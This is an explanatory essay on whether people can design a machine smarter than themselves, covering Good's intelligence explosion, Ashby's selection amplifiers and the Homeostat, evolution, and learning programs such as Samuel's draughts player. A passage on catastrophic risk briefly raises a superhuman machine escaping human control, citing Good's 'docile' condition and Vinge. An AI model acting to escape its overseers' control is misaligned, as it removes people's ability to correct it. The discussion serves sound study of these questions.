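# Whether one person can design a machine smarter than humans, or only people working together with existing tools

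## The question and its terms

Since the early decades of computing, people have disagreed about whether humans can design a machine more intelligent than themselves. The question is partly philosophical, because the answer depends on what "design" and "smarter" mean, and partly an engineering one, because it also depends on what people can build with the tools they have. Some hold that no human will ever do it. A common reply is that one person working alone cannot, but that this matters little because people use existing machines to build computers. Another is that "smarter than human" is too vague for the question to have an answer.

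All of these positions appear in a short exchange from 2008. On July 29, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), posted the essay *Interpersonal Morality* on the blog Overcoming Bias. A reader who signed as sophiesdad commented that a human cannot, "by definition", design a smarter-than-human machine, but can design a machine that then designs one.

Another commenter pointed out that these two claims conflict. If nothing can design something smarter than itself, the first machine is no smarter than the people who designed it, the second is no smarter than the first, and no later machine is ever smarter than those people. sophiesdad still maintained that machines of "around human" intelligence, running code that improves itself, would do the designing and that people could not, asking, "How could a human know what that is?" Someone asked how the machine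 could know. sophiesdad answered that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had not "known" that it was trying to beat Garry Kasparov. This answer undermines sophiesdad's own argument, because if a designer can succeed without knowing what the superior product will be like, people's lack of that knowledge doesn't prevent them from designing it.

One reader suggested that a single human might fail to design a machine smarter than humans where "a bunch of humans" would succeed, and added that billions of people had not done it in fifty years, so one person was unlikely to. A critic objected that the same could be said of anything not yet done, and that people who are confused about a problem cannot tell how much work is left in it. This is a good objection to the forecast, but it doesn't address whether a group could succeed where one person would fail.

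One commenter replied that no human today could design a modern microprocessor without existing design tools, so the claim that a human will never design a smarter-than-human machine is "safe but uninformative". People use smart tools to make smarter ones, the commenter argued, and it is reasonable to predict that smarter-than-human machines will come only from humans and existing smart machines working together.

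The two forecasts are closer than they sound. sophiesdad had already agreed that existing machines perform design tasks that would be impractical for humans alone, and both sides expected machines to take part in designing the superhuman machine. They disagreed about whether people would take part too. sophiesdad expected people's role to end with the machine before it, while the critic expected people to still be working on the design when the superhuman machine appeared.

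### Three readings of "a human can design it"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "human", which can refer to different answers about who does the designing. In its narrowest sense, it means a lone designer, who works without other people and without tools that others made, such as calculators or chip-design programs. It can also mean a group of people who use tools to measure, calculate and store information but make the choices themselves. Or it can mean a human-machine collaboration, in which people and existing machines each do part of the work of producing a new machine, including part of the thinking.

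Whether people can do a task depends on which people are meant and what tools they have. Suppose a school of 1,200 pupils needs a timetable without clashes, and on the first day of term a teacher falls ill, so the staff have to redo the whole timetable by morning. A deputy head working from memory alone cannot produce even the first version. An office full of staff with wall charts and card indexes can produce it over the summer, but cannot redo it overnight. The same staff with a scheduling program can do both.

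The number of people and the tools they have also vary independently. The commenter who brought up the microprocessor jokingly imagined an exercise from the year 2100 that gives a student four hours to design and build a smarter-than-human AI from open-source components. The student works alone, but other people did nearly all of the work beforehand by making the components. Someone who says "one person could do it" may mean a person like this student or one who designs the whole machine without such components, and these are very different situations.

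The line between a person using tools and a combined human-machine system is partly a matter of convention. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considers people who raise their abilities with brain implants, or who rely on technology so closely that it works as an extension of the mind. He sets the baseline for human intelligence at current human standards and counts these extended people as artificial systems. By that convention, a person with good enough equipment could be the smarter-than-human system, not just its maker. The convention is useful mainly because it keeps the baseline fixed. If "human" always included the latest tools, no machine that people could use would ever count as smarter than they are.

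### What counts as designing

In this report, the designer of a machine is whoever or whatever fixes the features that make it perform as it does. Specifying a goal is different, because it states what would count as success but leaves open how to achieve it. For example, a deputy head who types "no teacher in two rooms at once" into a timetabling program has specified a goal but has not yet designed a timetable. The program fixes most of what makes the timetable work when it selects one of the many permitted arrangements.

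Training falls somewhere between the two. People write an initial program and a rule for adjusting it, then run it on examples or let it practise. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a 2015 article by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, describes the usual procedure. The software identifies a face in an image, correctly or not, and the procedure then makes tiny changes to numbers inside the program. After trillions of machine cycles, the result can match or beat human performance. People choose the program's layout, the examples and the measure of success, all of which shape how the machine performs, but nobody picks the final values of those numbers. People therefore design only part of a trained machine, and the procedure determines the rest, even when a single engineer started the run.

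The answer depends on how much the word "design" covers. Chalmers distinguishes direct programming, where people write the whole program from scratch, from machine learning, artificial evolution (varying a population of programs and keeping the better ones) and copying a brain neuron by neuron. He doubted that direct programming would be the successful route and ruled out none of the others. If only direct programming counts as design, sophiesdad could turn out to be right simply because nobody builds the machine that way. If setting up a learning process also counts, the claim is much bolder and needs an argument.

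The word can also be used so loosely that less intelligent animals count as having "created" more intelligent ones through reproduction, variation and natural selection. Chalmers excludes this by reserving "creation" for something more direct. The definition given above has a similar effect, since a parent animal determines very little of what makes its distant descendants intelligent. An engineer who chooses a training method and a measure of success determines much more, though how much more depends on the case.

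### What counts as smarter

The commenter who discussed the microprocessor also objected that talk of machines surpassing human intelligence assumes a one-dimensional scale of smartness that nobody has defined. sophiesdad had quoted a correspondent, Bruno Marchal, who considers the bare, unprogrammed computer already smarter than humans in some way. The commenter said that using "smart" this way makes comparison with human intelligence impossible.

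A machine is superhuman at a task if it scores higher on that task than the best human results in the comparison. "Smarter" is used here in a narrow sense, to mean superhuman at some task that the speaker names. By this definition, people can certainly build a smarter machine, and that part of the dispute has been settled since Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion at chess in 1997.

sophiesdad would not have accepted the example. Deep Blue was fast, in sophiesdad's view, and a quantum computer would be faster still, but neither has superhuman intelligence. Chalmers also keeps the two apart, and stipulates that a gain in speed with no other relevant change is no gain in intelligence. The task-based sense is blunter: a higher score is a higher score, whether it comes from insight or from brute calculation. That loses something if the question is what minds are. It loses less if the question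 is what a machine can bring about, and for his own argument Chalmers too measures intelligence wholly by behavior.

Under the narrower term, "can people build a machine smarter than people?" becomes a separate question for each task. Koch gives a sense of how many tasks there are by noting that an ordinary person can drive, ski, converse on almost any subject, serve on a jury, and plan for a retirement decades away. Deep Blue can do none of these. The tasks are not equally important here, because one of them is designing machines. Chalmers gives a version of his argument on this point that does not rely on a general notion of intelligence. It requires some capacity G, such as programming ability, where a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also requires that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that G brings with it some other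 capacity people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. Each of these conditions can fail, and whether they hold is a factual question about specific abilities.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that machines might design better machines in this way goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to outdo humans by a wide margin at every intellectual task, not just one.

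Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. If people designed such a machine, it could therefore design one better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make. Chalmers's quotation ends there, but Koch's article includes Good's condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

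Good still gave people a large part in designing the first ultraintelligent machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he held that designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He saw human and machine abilities as complementary. In a line from the paper quoted on organism.earth, he wrote that the machine has the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and man in imagination. Ultraintelligent machines, rather than people, would then design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. He thought it more probable than not that this would begin within the twentieth century, but it did not.

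Chalmers restates the argument to make its assumptions easier to see. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, let AI₀ be whoever or whatever created it, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between the two. Each machine AIₙ then creates a successor, AIₙ₊₁, that is more intelligent by at least δ. If the series continues, it eventually reaches a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

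He names several ways the thesis could be false. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or it may not go together with skill at design. Returns may also shrink, so that a 10 percent gain in one generation yields 5 percent in the next and 2.5 percent in the one after. If the gains keep halving, they never compound to more than about 21 percent, and no explosion occurs.

Good's argument has a further gap, which depends on how "a human can design it" is read. Good compares his machine with any *one* man. Suppose the first machine to pass that test comes from a laboratory where a thousand people work with machines that already do part of the designing. The new machine may be a better designer than each of the thousand but worse than all of them working together with their equipment. It then cannot yet design, on its own, a better successor than the laboratory could. Good's step from "better than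 any man" to "able to design something better than itself" holds if a lone designer produced the machine, but if a collaboration did, the machine has to outdo the collaboration. Chalmers's version can accommodate this correction, since AI₀ may be human or artificial, but δ then has to start from the level of the whole laboratory, which is well above that of its cleverest member. The laboratory can also put the new machine to work alongside everyone else, which may speed up progress, but more gradually than Good described.

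Which reading is true matters for catastrophic risk because it affects who could produce such a machine, how suddenly it could arrive, and whether people would still be taking part in the design. Chalmers lists the end of the human race among the dangers of an intelligence explosion. Koch took the organizations capable of designing AI systems to be mainly national governments and private corporations, which are few enough to watch; the student of 2100 with four hours and free components would be one of millions. Discussing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Koch also warned that the machine might arrive without a signal, unlike supersonic flight, which was announced by a sonic boom. That worry is greatest if a single design can surpass human intelligence in one step. If machines take over the design work piece by piece, outsiders can measure their growing share, and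 the people still doing the rest can notice a problem or refuse to continue. Once machines do all of it, people have to rely on the docility that Good made a condition. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

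## How a designer can build something that chooses better than he does

Good's argument requires people to make something more intelligent than themselves once, which many have thought impossible. The technology writer Kevin Kelly sets out the doubt in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on his blog The Technium. Puppets can't breathe and statues don't reproduce, so the things people make seem to have fewer powers than their makers. If people make an intelligence greater than their own, the extra intelligence has to come from somewhere, and it is hard to see how it could come from people who don't have it. Kelly calls making something that exceeds its maker "up-creation".

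He also points out that up-creation is common. Some great men had less remarkable fathers, and schoolchildren use calculators that do arithmetic thousands of times better than they will. A calculator is an easy case, though, because its designers know the rules of arithmetic and could work out any of its answers by hand, given enough time. The intuition is much stronger for a machine that has to find answers its designers have no method for finding.

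In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), W. Ross Ashby addressed a more exact version of the doubt. Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He imagined a critic who argues that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. Ashby found this plausible enough to need a careful answer. He wanted to show that "quite averagely human" builders could make a machine to solve problems beyond the human intellect.

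Ashby had a practical reason for wanting such a machine. Intelligence tests had found few people with IQs over 150 and nobody over 200, so he saw little hope of finding a genius who could sort out a modern economy. He suggested that the Romans may have considered breeding stronger slaves for heavy work, but the real gain came when Watt's steam engine let people draw on power in nature. A workman with a thousand horsepower has about ten thousand times the power of his muscles, and Ashby remarked that an "intelligence-amplifier" of the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. That figure is meaningless as a measurement because IQ scores rank people against other people, but the comparison with power is useful, and most of his argument builds on it.

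### Problem-solving as selection

Because people have problems and want answers, Ashby asked where answers come from rather than what intelligence really is. He concluded that solving a problem means selecting an acceptable answer from the possible ones. In one intelligence test he describes, an examiner shows a child a toy car, a dog and a shoe, hides all three, covers the dog, and asks what is under the cover. The child passes by picking "dog" out of all the words it could have said. Staying alive is the same kind of problem, because an animal has to select the actions that keep its food and water within safe limits from all those it could take.

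Producing possible answers is easy. Ashby took an equation 13 symbols long, where each symbol could be any of 50 letters and signs. There are 50¹³ such strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits can specify any one of them. Suppose each turn a gas molecule makes to the left or right after a collision stands for a binary digit. By his calculation, the molecules in one cubic centimeter of air then produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce false equations just as often, so nobody can learn mathematics from them. A child who learns mathematics writes fewer kinds of equation than before, because the child stops writing the false ones. Ashby thought a genius should be admired for the rare ability to tell which ideas to keep, rather than for having many ideas.

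Selection in this sense can be measured in bits. A choice that halves the set of possibilities is one bit. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes ten bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. The amount of selection depends on the set as well as on the item, so it can be very different for two people who pick the same thing from different sets.

A skeptic could object that Ashby assumes the set of candidates already exists, when the hard part of a new scientific theory is thinking of it at all. In one sense the set always exists, because anyone can list every string of symbols up to a given length, and the theory will be somewhere on the list. But the list is enormous, so treating discovery as selection turns the difficulty of having the idea into the difficulty of searching for it.

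### Selection in two stages

A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running, though Ashby supposed that medieval engineers must often have concluded that no machine could amplify a man's power. They knew that a lever or a pulley gives out no more work than a man puts in. The stoker first lifts the coal, and the energy he spends equals the work he does on it. The coal then burns and releases far more energy, which turns the factory's wheels. Energy is still conserved, because the extra energy comes from the coal.

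Ashby proposed doing the same with selection. A gardener picks a sieve, which then picks out the stones. A firm's directors appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff. In the paper's best worked example, a man needs to telephone a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He decides on Green, which is a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit choice because 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000. A device that lets a small selection set off a larger one in this way is a selection amplifier.

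The arithmetic is right, but the example is weaker than it looks. The secretary does not judge plumbers. She looks up a name in a list that somebody else compiled, so her 15.6 bits do not help if Green is a bad plumber. The man could also have looked up the number himself. Bits measure how far a choice narrows a set, not whether the choice was good or difficult. The example therefore refutes the claim that a system can do no more selecting than the person directing it, but it does not yet show a system selecting something the person could not.

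Suppose a locksmith has 1,024 unmarked keys and doesn't know which one opens a locked door. He builds a machine that tries keys at random and stops when the door opens. The machine ends up holding the right key, which the locksmith could not have picked out. The critic claims that a device selects only what its designer made it to select. That is true of the description "the key that opens this door", which the locksmith built the machine to satisfy, but not of the particular key, since he didn't know which one it was. The claim would have to be true of the particular key for the critic to conclude that the machine can do no more than its designer.

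A designer can therefore manage without being able to say in advance what the solution looks like, which was sophiesdad's worry, if he has a way to produce candidates and a test that only solutions pass.

Ashby described how a machine could apply such a test to a whole society. The designers might ask for an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. They then connect the economy to a solving machine that comes to rest only when all three conditions hold and otherwise keeps changing the economy's settings. The combined system can settle only where both of its parts can, so any state it settles in meets the conditions. Ashby compared this to the way an engineer uses a natural process to lift ore, by tying the load to an engine so that the engine can run down only by lifting it.

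He also gave a proof, in the language of set theory, that if the combined system settles, it settles in a state that meets the conditions. The proof doesn't show that the system will settle within any useful time. The machine also checks only those conditions, so an economy that met them by terrorizing its citizens would pass. And if the machine ran its trials on the real economy, people would have to live through every arrangement it rejected.

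### The Homeostat

Ashby had already built a small device that works this way, the Homeostat, which he finished in 1948 using four Royal Air Force bomb-control units. Each of its four boxes affects the others and moves a needle, and the device is at rest only when all four needles are steady at the center. A bystander may change the connections in any way. If the needles then drift away, a further mechanism repeatedly changes the settings inside the boxes until the needles return and stay at the center.

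The new settings come from a table of random numbers, which gave about 300,000 combinations. Ashby supplied all of them without working out which combination would deal with which disturbance. If only one of the 300,000 worked in a given case, finding it would be a selection of about 18 bits. If one in a thousand worked, the selection would be about 10 bits, and the device would need about a thousand trials on average.

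Ashby foresaw the objection that the designer had still supplied all the variety, because he had put in the table. He proposed replacing the table with a noisy vacuum tube, connected to the boxes while the needles are off center and cut off once they are steady, so that the candidates no longer come from the designer. According to an introduction to another of his papers, in Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), Ashby credited the Homeostat's new behavior entirely to this random resetting of one level by another, and not to any inner tendency to change. Saying that a machine "improves itself" can obscure the fact that, in the Homeostat, one part resets another until a fixed test is met.

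The Homeostat demonstrates a method but is a very modest problem-solver. It gives the critic a physical example of a machine finding a setting that its designer did not choose. However, keeping four needles centered is within human ability, and an engineer with enough time could probably calculate settings that would do it, so the device does not show that a machine can find a setting its designer could not have found.

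### Where the extra information comes from

By the time Ashby wrote about intelligence-amplifiers, he had been asking for several years whether a machine could outplay its designer at chess. A February 1950 article, reprinted by Scientific American as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, had already said that a machine might well defeat the person who wrote its program. In 1952 Ashby brought the question to one of the Macy conferences, a series of small meetings where mathematicians, engineers and biologists discussed feedback and information. The engineer Julian Bigelow objected that random noise adds no information. If Ashby's machine gets its new moves from noise, it is hard to see how those moves could make it a better player than its designer.

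Bigelow was right about noise. A list of random numbers contains no information about chess, and a coin toss doesn't help you pick the better plumber. Noise supplies the candidates, but the information about which one to keep comes from testing them. If the locksmith's machine picked one key at random and stopped, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of having the right one. It does better because it keeps trying keys until one opens the lock. By then it has made a ten-bit selection, and all the information it used has come from the lock.

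Ashby's published work takes the same position. In *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), he held that neither a person nor a computer can select better than chance except by receiving and processing information. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who chaired the Macy meetings, had made a similar point in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (1952), saying that no empiricist expects to find exceptions to natural law in men or machines. A human designer inherited a brain shaped by natural selection and then spent decades learning from his surroundings. If a person can acquire ability from the world, there is no paradox in a machine doing the same, and the machine may receive information that the person never had.

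Ashby's journal paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* (1952) is mainly about the source of the information a machine uses. Roger Conant reprinted it in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981), a collection of Ashby's writings, and summarized the argument in his introduction to the chapter. The question is whether a machine can show more "design" than its designer put into it. Proponents of the theological Argument from Design, who infer God from the order in nature, take it as self-evident that it cannot. By Conant's account, Ashby replied that it can if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. The machine's true designer is then the explicit designer together with the environment.

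By the definition of a designer given earlier, the environment is part of the designer, because the lock, not the locksmith, determines which key the machine keeps. The machine may not exceed the locksmith and the lock combined, but it still exceeds the locksmith, and the dispute is about people like him. So the old intuition, when applied to humans and their environment together, does not support the claim that no human can build a machine smarter than humans.

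In describing his series of ever-better machines, Good assumed that a better designer is what it takes to produce a better design. But if some of the design comes from trials in the environment, a cleverer machine may still have to wait for their results, just as a cleverer locksmith can't tell which of a thousand unmarked keys fits without trying them. The machine may choose better trials and need fewer of them, but it still needs information from outside.

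### The cost of search

The most serious objection to Ashby's method is that it could take too long. Trying every possibility is feasible in tic-tac-toe. In *Some moral and technical consequences of automation*, adapted from a 1959 lecture, the mathematician Norbert Wiener observed that there is no comparably complete theory of chess, war or business competition. Players in all three have to rely on incomplete evaluations.

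Ashby illustrated the numbers with a chess position in which each side has ten men and each man has about six moves. He estimated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both sides. His estimate is far too high because it multiplies the options as if all ten men moved at every turn. A player moves only one man per turn, and so has about 60 options. Four turns give 60⁴ possibilities, or about 13 million, which the same machine could check in about 13 seconds. The error still illustrates Ashby's later argument that the size of a search depends heavily on how the parts of the problem combine.

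His other example is valid. Suppose a solution has 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values, such as a school timetable with 1,000 lessons and 100 possible slots for each. If only the complete timetable can be tested, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to try. At one a second, that would take roughly 10¹⁹⁹³ years. A machine that tested a million every microsecond would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. But if each lesson could be placed independently of the others, and the machine could tell at once whether it had placed that lesson correctly, it would need at most 100 trials per lesson, or 100,000 in total. At one a second, those would take a little over a day.

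Most problems fall between these extremes. A timetable is hard to design because its components depend on each other: lessons compete for teachers and rooms. If the 1,000 components formed 500 separate pairs, the search would take 5 million trials, or about 58 days at one per second. If they formed 100 groups of ten, it would take 10²² trials, or about 300 trillion years. So moderate interaction is enough to make plain trial and error useless, even when the problem divides into a hundred unconnected parts.

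Ashby thought that social and economic systems divide more easily than they appear to, because many of their variables stay constant for long stretches and so temporarily separate the parts on either side of them. He supported this with Claude Shannon's result about electrical switching. Building every possible switching function took an absurdly high number of parts, but the functions that engineers actually wanted had hidden regularities and needed far fewer. The analogy is encouraging but doesn't show that economies divide the same way, since wages, prices and employment plainly affect one another. Ashby admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately, and claimed only that the method might work.

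He described several other ways to shorten a search, such as searching a model instead of the real thing. Leverrier and Adams found Neptune by calculating where a planet would have to be to explain the irregular motion of Uranus. This took months, while sweeping the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. The method is worthwhile when translating the problem into the model, searching there, and translating the answer back takes less time than searching directly. Searching a model would also spare people from living through the solving machine's failed economies, provided the model was accurate.

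Constraints also help. If the four legs of a chair could move separately, they would have 24 degrees of freedom, but because they are joined, the chair has only six. Any law that connects the parts of a problem removes possibilities in the same way. Continuity is an especially useful constraint. When a small change in an aircraft's design makes a small change in its performance, an engineer can test a few designs and move toward the better ones. He has to test many more where performance jumps, as it does near the speed of sound. Ashby wrote in 1953, in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, that in an environment with no constraints, the brain can do no better than search at random.

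Knowledge from earlier problems narrows the search further. Ashby drew two grids in which a searcher looks for black squares. In one, the black squares are scattered at random, and finding one takes about 3.6 trials on average. In the other, they occur only in certain quarters of the grid. A searcher who knows this can move elsewhere after two white squares in a row, which lowers the average to about 2.4. Knowing what partial progress looks like can save much more. In a 1961 summary in *Chess*, an ashby.info index to his private journal, Ashby wrote that knowing intermediate goals "can cut the time fabulously".

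The shortest possible search uses questions that each rule out half of the remaining candidates, whatever the answer. The timetable with 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations needs only about 6,650 such questions, which would take less than two hours at one a second. But someone or something has to be able to answer them, and "Is the right timetable in this half of the list?" is usually as hard a question as the original problem. Finding out that a particular timetable is wrong is easy, but it rules out only that one.

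These savings complicate Ashby's reply to his critic, because people supply much of the knowledge that shortens the search. The more a machine depends on that knowledge, the larger people's share of the design. Their knowledge can also be wrong. According to a 1951 summary in the same index, eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much". If a designer rules out every option he considers bad, the machine can't find any good ones among them, and to that extent the critic is right about his machine. To get better choices than his own, the designer has to let the machine try options he would have rejected, and he has to have the resources to run the trials.

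### Evolution

Evolution is the clearest example of an unintelligent process producing intelligence. Kelly traces every living creature back through an unbroken line of ancestors to a first cell about four billion years ago. Nothing in the process was intelligent at the start, and the only feedback on each creature was what he calls the yes or no of death, yet the process produced human minds.

Kelly sees two explanations of where the added ability came from and is happy with neither. Either it came from nothing, or it was already present in the universe, as believers in Intelligent Design and various mystics hold. Ashby's account of selection provides a third. Mutation varies organisms at random, and the environment removes many of those that do badly in it. Over many generations, the survivors' genes come to reflect what works in that environment, much as the locksmith's machine ends up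 with the key that fits the lock. Ashby saw "the closest formal similarity" between Darwinian selection and his solving machine. As early as 1951, he had indexed a page of his journal under "Evolution as information amplifier".

Selection can also happen in two stages in a living creature. In a book passage quoted on the web page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, Ashby says that genes can provide a mechanism that will tend to adapt to whatever environment acts on it. The genes specify a brain, which learns from experience the useful actions they don't specify. Similarly, a person who builds a learning machine sets up the mechanism and lets its experience determine many of its later choices.

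Kelly complains that biologists can say how evolution creates something greater than itself but not why. We need only the "how" to answer whether a designer can exceed himself. If evolution produced people, then the principle that a product can't be more intelligent than what produced it is false.

Evolution is weaker evidence about whether people can repeat the feat. It had billions of years and a planet full of organisms. Most lineages never developed anything like human intelligence, so evolution doesn't reliably produce it. The existence of human minds doesn't show that they were likely to evolve either, because nobody would be here to ask the question if they hadn't. But people have advantages that evolution lacked. They can test a design on paper before building it, and they can select directly for the ability they want, as stockbreeders do. Ashby noted that breeding goes faster when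 small genetic changes produce small changes in the animal, and he thought evolution would have been far slower if this had rarely been the case.

### Whether human minds are good enough

Kelly accepts that evolution is a case of up-creation but doubts that people can do the same with minds. He says a frog could not invent a mind greater than its own, and a chimpanzee probably couldn't either. Making a superior mind may take a minimum level of intelligence, and people assume without proof that humanity as a whole has it. (John von Neumann proposed a threshold for machines that make other machines, but his was one of complexity.) Kelly warns that people mistake being able to vaguely imagine a greater mind for being able to build one.

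Evolution produced minds without having one, so if there is a threshold of this kind, it must be a minimum intelligence for producing them deliberately and in a reasonable time. Ashby's argument suggests that this requires somebody to state a test for success, build a device that applies it, and provide enough trials. A frog can do none of these things. A chimpanzee can try things out and remember what worked, but it can't build a machine that does so in its place. People can, and the Homeostat is an example. For this purpose, people therefore differ from chimpanzees more than Kelly allows when he suggests that the difference may be just a more active imagination.

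Kelly also played down the evidence available to him. He called the record of up-creation "negative and bleak", and he discounted even its only promising case, Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. Kasparov had found one of the computer's moves so brilliant that he suspected a human behind it, and Kelly concluded that the intelligence that beat him was very much like a human's. But a machine that beats the world champion is superhuman at chess even if it plays like a human. Kelly himself writes earlier in the essay that such a program has to be smarter at chess than any human. There was also an earlier case than Deep Blue. Conant reported in 1981 that a program had just beaten the world champion at backgammon, although dice play a part in the game and one match is thin evidence. Programs have since become much better than their makers at draughts and Go too.

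Kelly has a stronger case when he calls a more ambitious claim an act of faith. The claim is that once minds reach the threshold, they can create every possible mind, either directly or through a series of ever-greater ones. Neither Ashby's argument nor evolution proves this, but the dispute doesn't depend on it. People could build a machine that designs machines better than they do even if some conceivable minds remained impossible to create.

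For that narrower goal, Kelly's doubt comes down to whether the designer can test candidates accurately and often enough. A chess program's makers can tell whether it has won, and each game takes very little time and computing. Someone who wants a machine that designs better machines can also test candidates by having each one design a machine and measuring how well it performs. But each trial then requires building and testing a whole new machine, and the measurements have to capture what people want from it. A designer with a quick, accurate test can let a machine search far beyond his own ideas. If he judges each answer only by his own opinion, he will get a machine that satisfies that opinion even where it is mistaken.

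## How practice and checking take a machine past its makers

Yudkowsky, whose essay had set off the exchange with sophiesdad in July 2008, returned to the question on November 2 of that year in *Building Something Smarter*, where he asked how anyone could write a program that plays better chess than its author. According to a summary in the discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] Building Something Smarter*, he concluded that people can create something better than themselves, that they have already done so, and that this is not a paradox.

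If a programmer wrote down what he considers a good move for each chess position and had a program play those moves back, the program would play no better than he does, because it could only make moves he had already chosen. Bostrom and Yudkowsky apply this to Deep Blue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to enter a move for each. Even if IBM's programmers could have done it, they were not world champions, and a machine that repeated their moves could not have beaten Kasparov.

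The limit is a little looser than this suggests. A programmer who spent a week on each position would record better moves than he finds in a timed game, and the program would never get tired. If ten grandmasters argued over each position and entered the move they agreed on, the program might well beat each of them, but it would never play a good move that all ten had overlooked.

To get past that limit, the programmer has to write a search for winning moves instead of a list of them. The programmer supplies the rules, the definition of winning and the search method. The program then works out which moves are legal, looks ahead at the replies, and picks the move that seems most likely to lead to a win.

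The designer also has to give up predicting the machine's exact moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that Deep Blue's programmers could not predict how it would respond to a particular attack on its king, because it calculated the consequences of moves more accurately than they could. They could still justifiably predict that its moves would tend to win games. The locksmith with his 1,024 keys is in the same position. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this sounds odd coming from an engineer, and they imagine one who has no idea how his airplane will fly but promises that it is very safe. His promise is credible only if he has good grounds for it, as the chess programmers did, since they knew the rules exactly and could play as many test games as they liked.

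Yudkowsky thought that such tests usually add little to a design. If an engineer tests four promising designs and keeps the best, the testing contributes at most two bits of selection, and the rest has to come from the engineer's thinking. One reader objected that this thinking depends on many earlier tests, such as those of the strength of metals and the resistance of air, and that other people did most of them. Someone in the later thread added that a test also tells an engineer whether his best attempt is good enough to trust. Willison (2007) posted the opposite view to Yudkowsky's on his blog, quoting a warning to programmers never to think they can design something better than massive trial and error with feedback produces, since that is "giving your intelligence much too much credit".

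The disagreement is partly about how many tests there are and what happens after each one. Choosing the best of a million finished designs provides only about 20 bits of information. But if a program adjusts itself after each of a million tests, and each test has two possible results, the tests can provide up to a million bits in total. A computer can run that many tests by playing games, which is more than people could run by rebuilding a car.

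### Samuel's draughts program

A program that improves through practice repeats a loop in which it attempts a task, a scoring signal measures the attempt, and a rule adjusts the program before it tries again. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had such a loop working on draughts (checkers) by the 1950s. His paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two versions.

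In the simpler version, rote learning, the program saved positions along with the scores it had worked out for them by looking ahead. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a saved position whose score already reflected three further moves, it was in effect looking six moves ahead without any extra searching. After it had saved about 53,000 positions, it played openings and endings fairly well and the middle of the game badly. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice". One weakness was that when it found several ways to win, it had no reason to prefer the quickest, so it might keep delaying the win.

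In the other version, the program learned how to judge positions it had never seen. It scored a position by adding up features such as the difference in pieces and the freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel listed features he thought might matter, but he didn't tell the program how much each one mattered, or even whether it was good or bad. The program scored the current position directly, then looked ahead and scored it again from the positions that could follow. It treated the second score as more accurate and changed the weights to bring the first closer to it. One copy of the program adjusted its weights this way while playing against another copy whose weights stayed fixed. When the learning copy proved better, the other copy took on its weights, and the process started again.

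This loop can fail if the program gives every position the same score. The two scores it compares would then always agree, leaving nothing to correct, and it would play terribly. Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight for the difference in pieces, which tied the scores to something that usually matters in a real game.

Samuel reported that in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time, the program could learn to play better draughts than the person who wrote it. He had given it only the rules, a sense of direction, and his list of features, which he called redundant and incomplete.

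Samuel was no master, however, and beating him was much easier than beating the best players. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a greatly improved program that still could not outplay draughts masters. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel wrote that two basic assumptions behind the earlier work now seemed untenable. His program showed that a machine can exceed its maker at a task the maker understands well, but it wasn't superhuman at draughts.

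### Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero

Deep Blue became superhuman at chess with very little learning. According to Kasparov, it evaluated 200 million possible moves a second. Its makers gave it a library of openings, a large set of features for judging positions, and exact results for endings with few pieces left. People set most of the feature weights by hand.

Deep Blue could beat the world champion using judgments that came from weaker players because searching corrects many of the errors in those judgments. The further ahead a program looks, the less it depends on its makers' opinions. Suppose the scoring rule rates a position highly because Deep Blue has just won a queen. If the search goes a few moves further and finds that the opponent can then force checkmate, the scoring error no longer matters, because the rules of chess determine what counts as checkmate.

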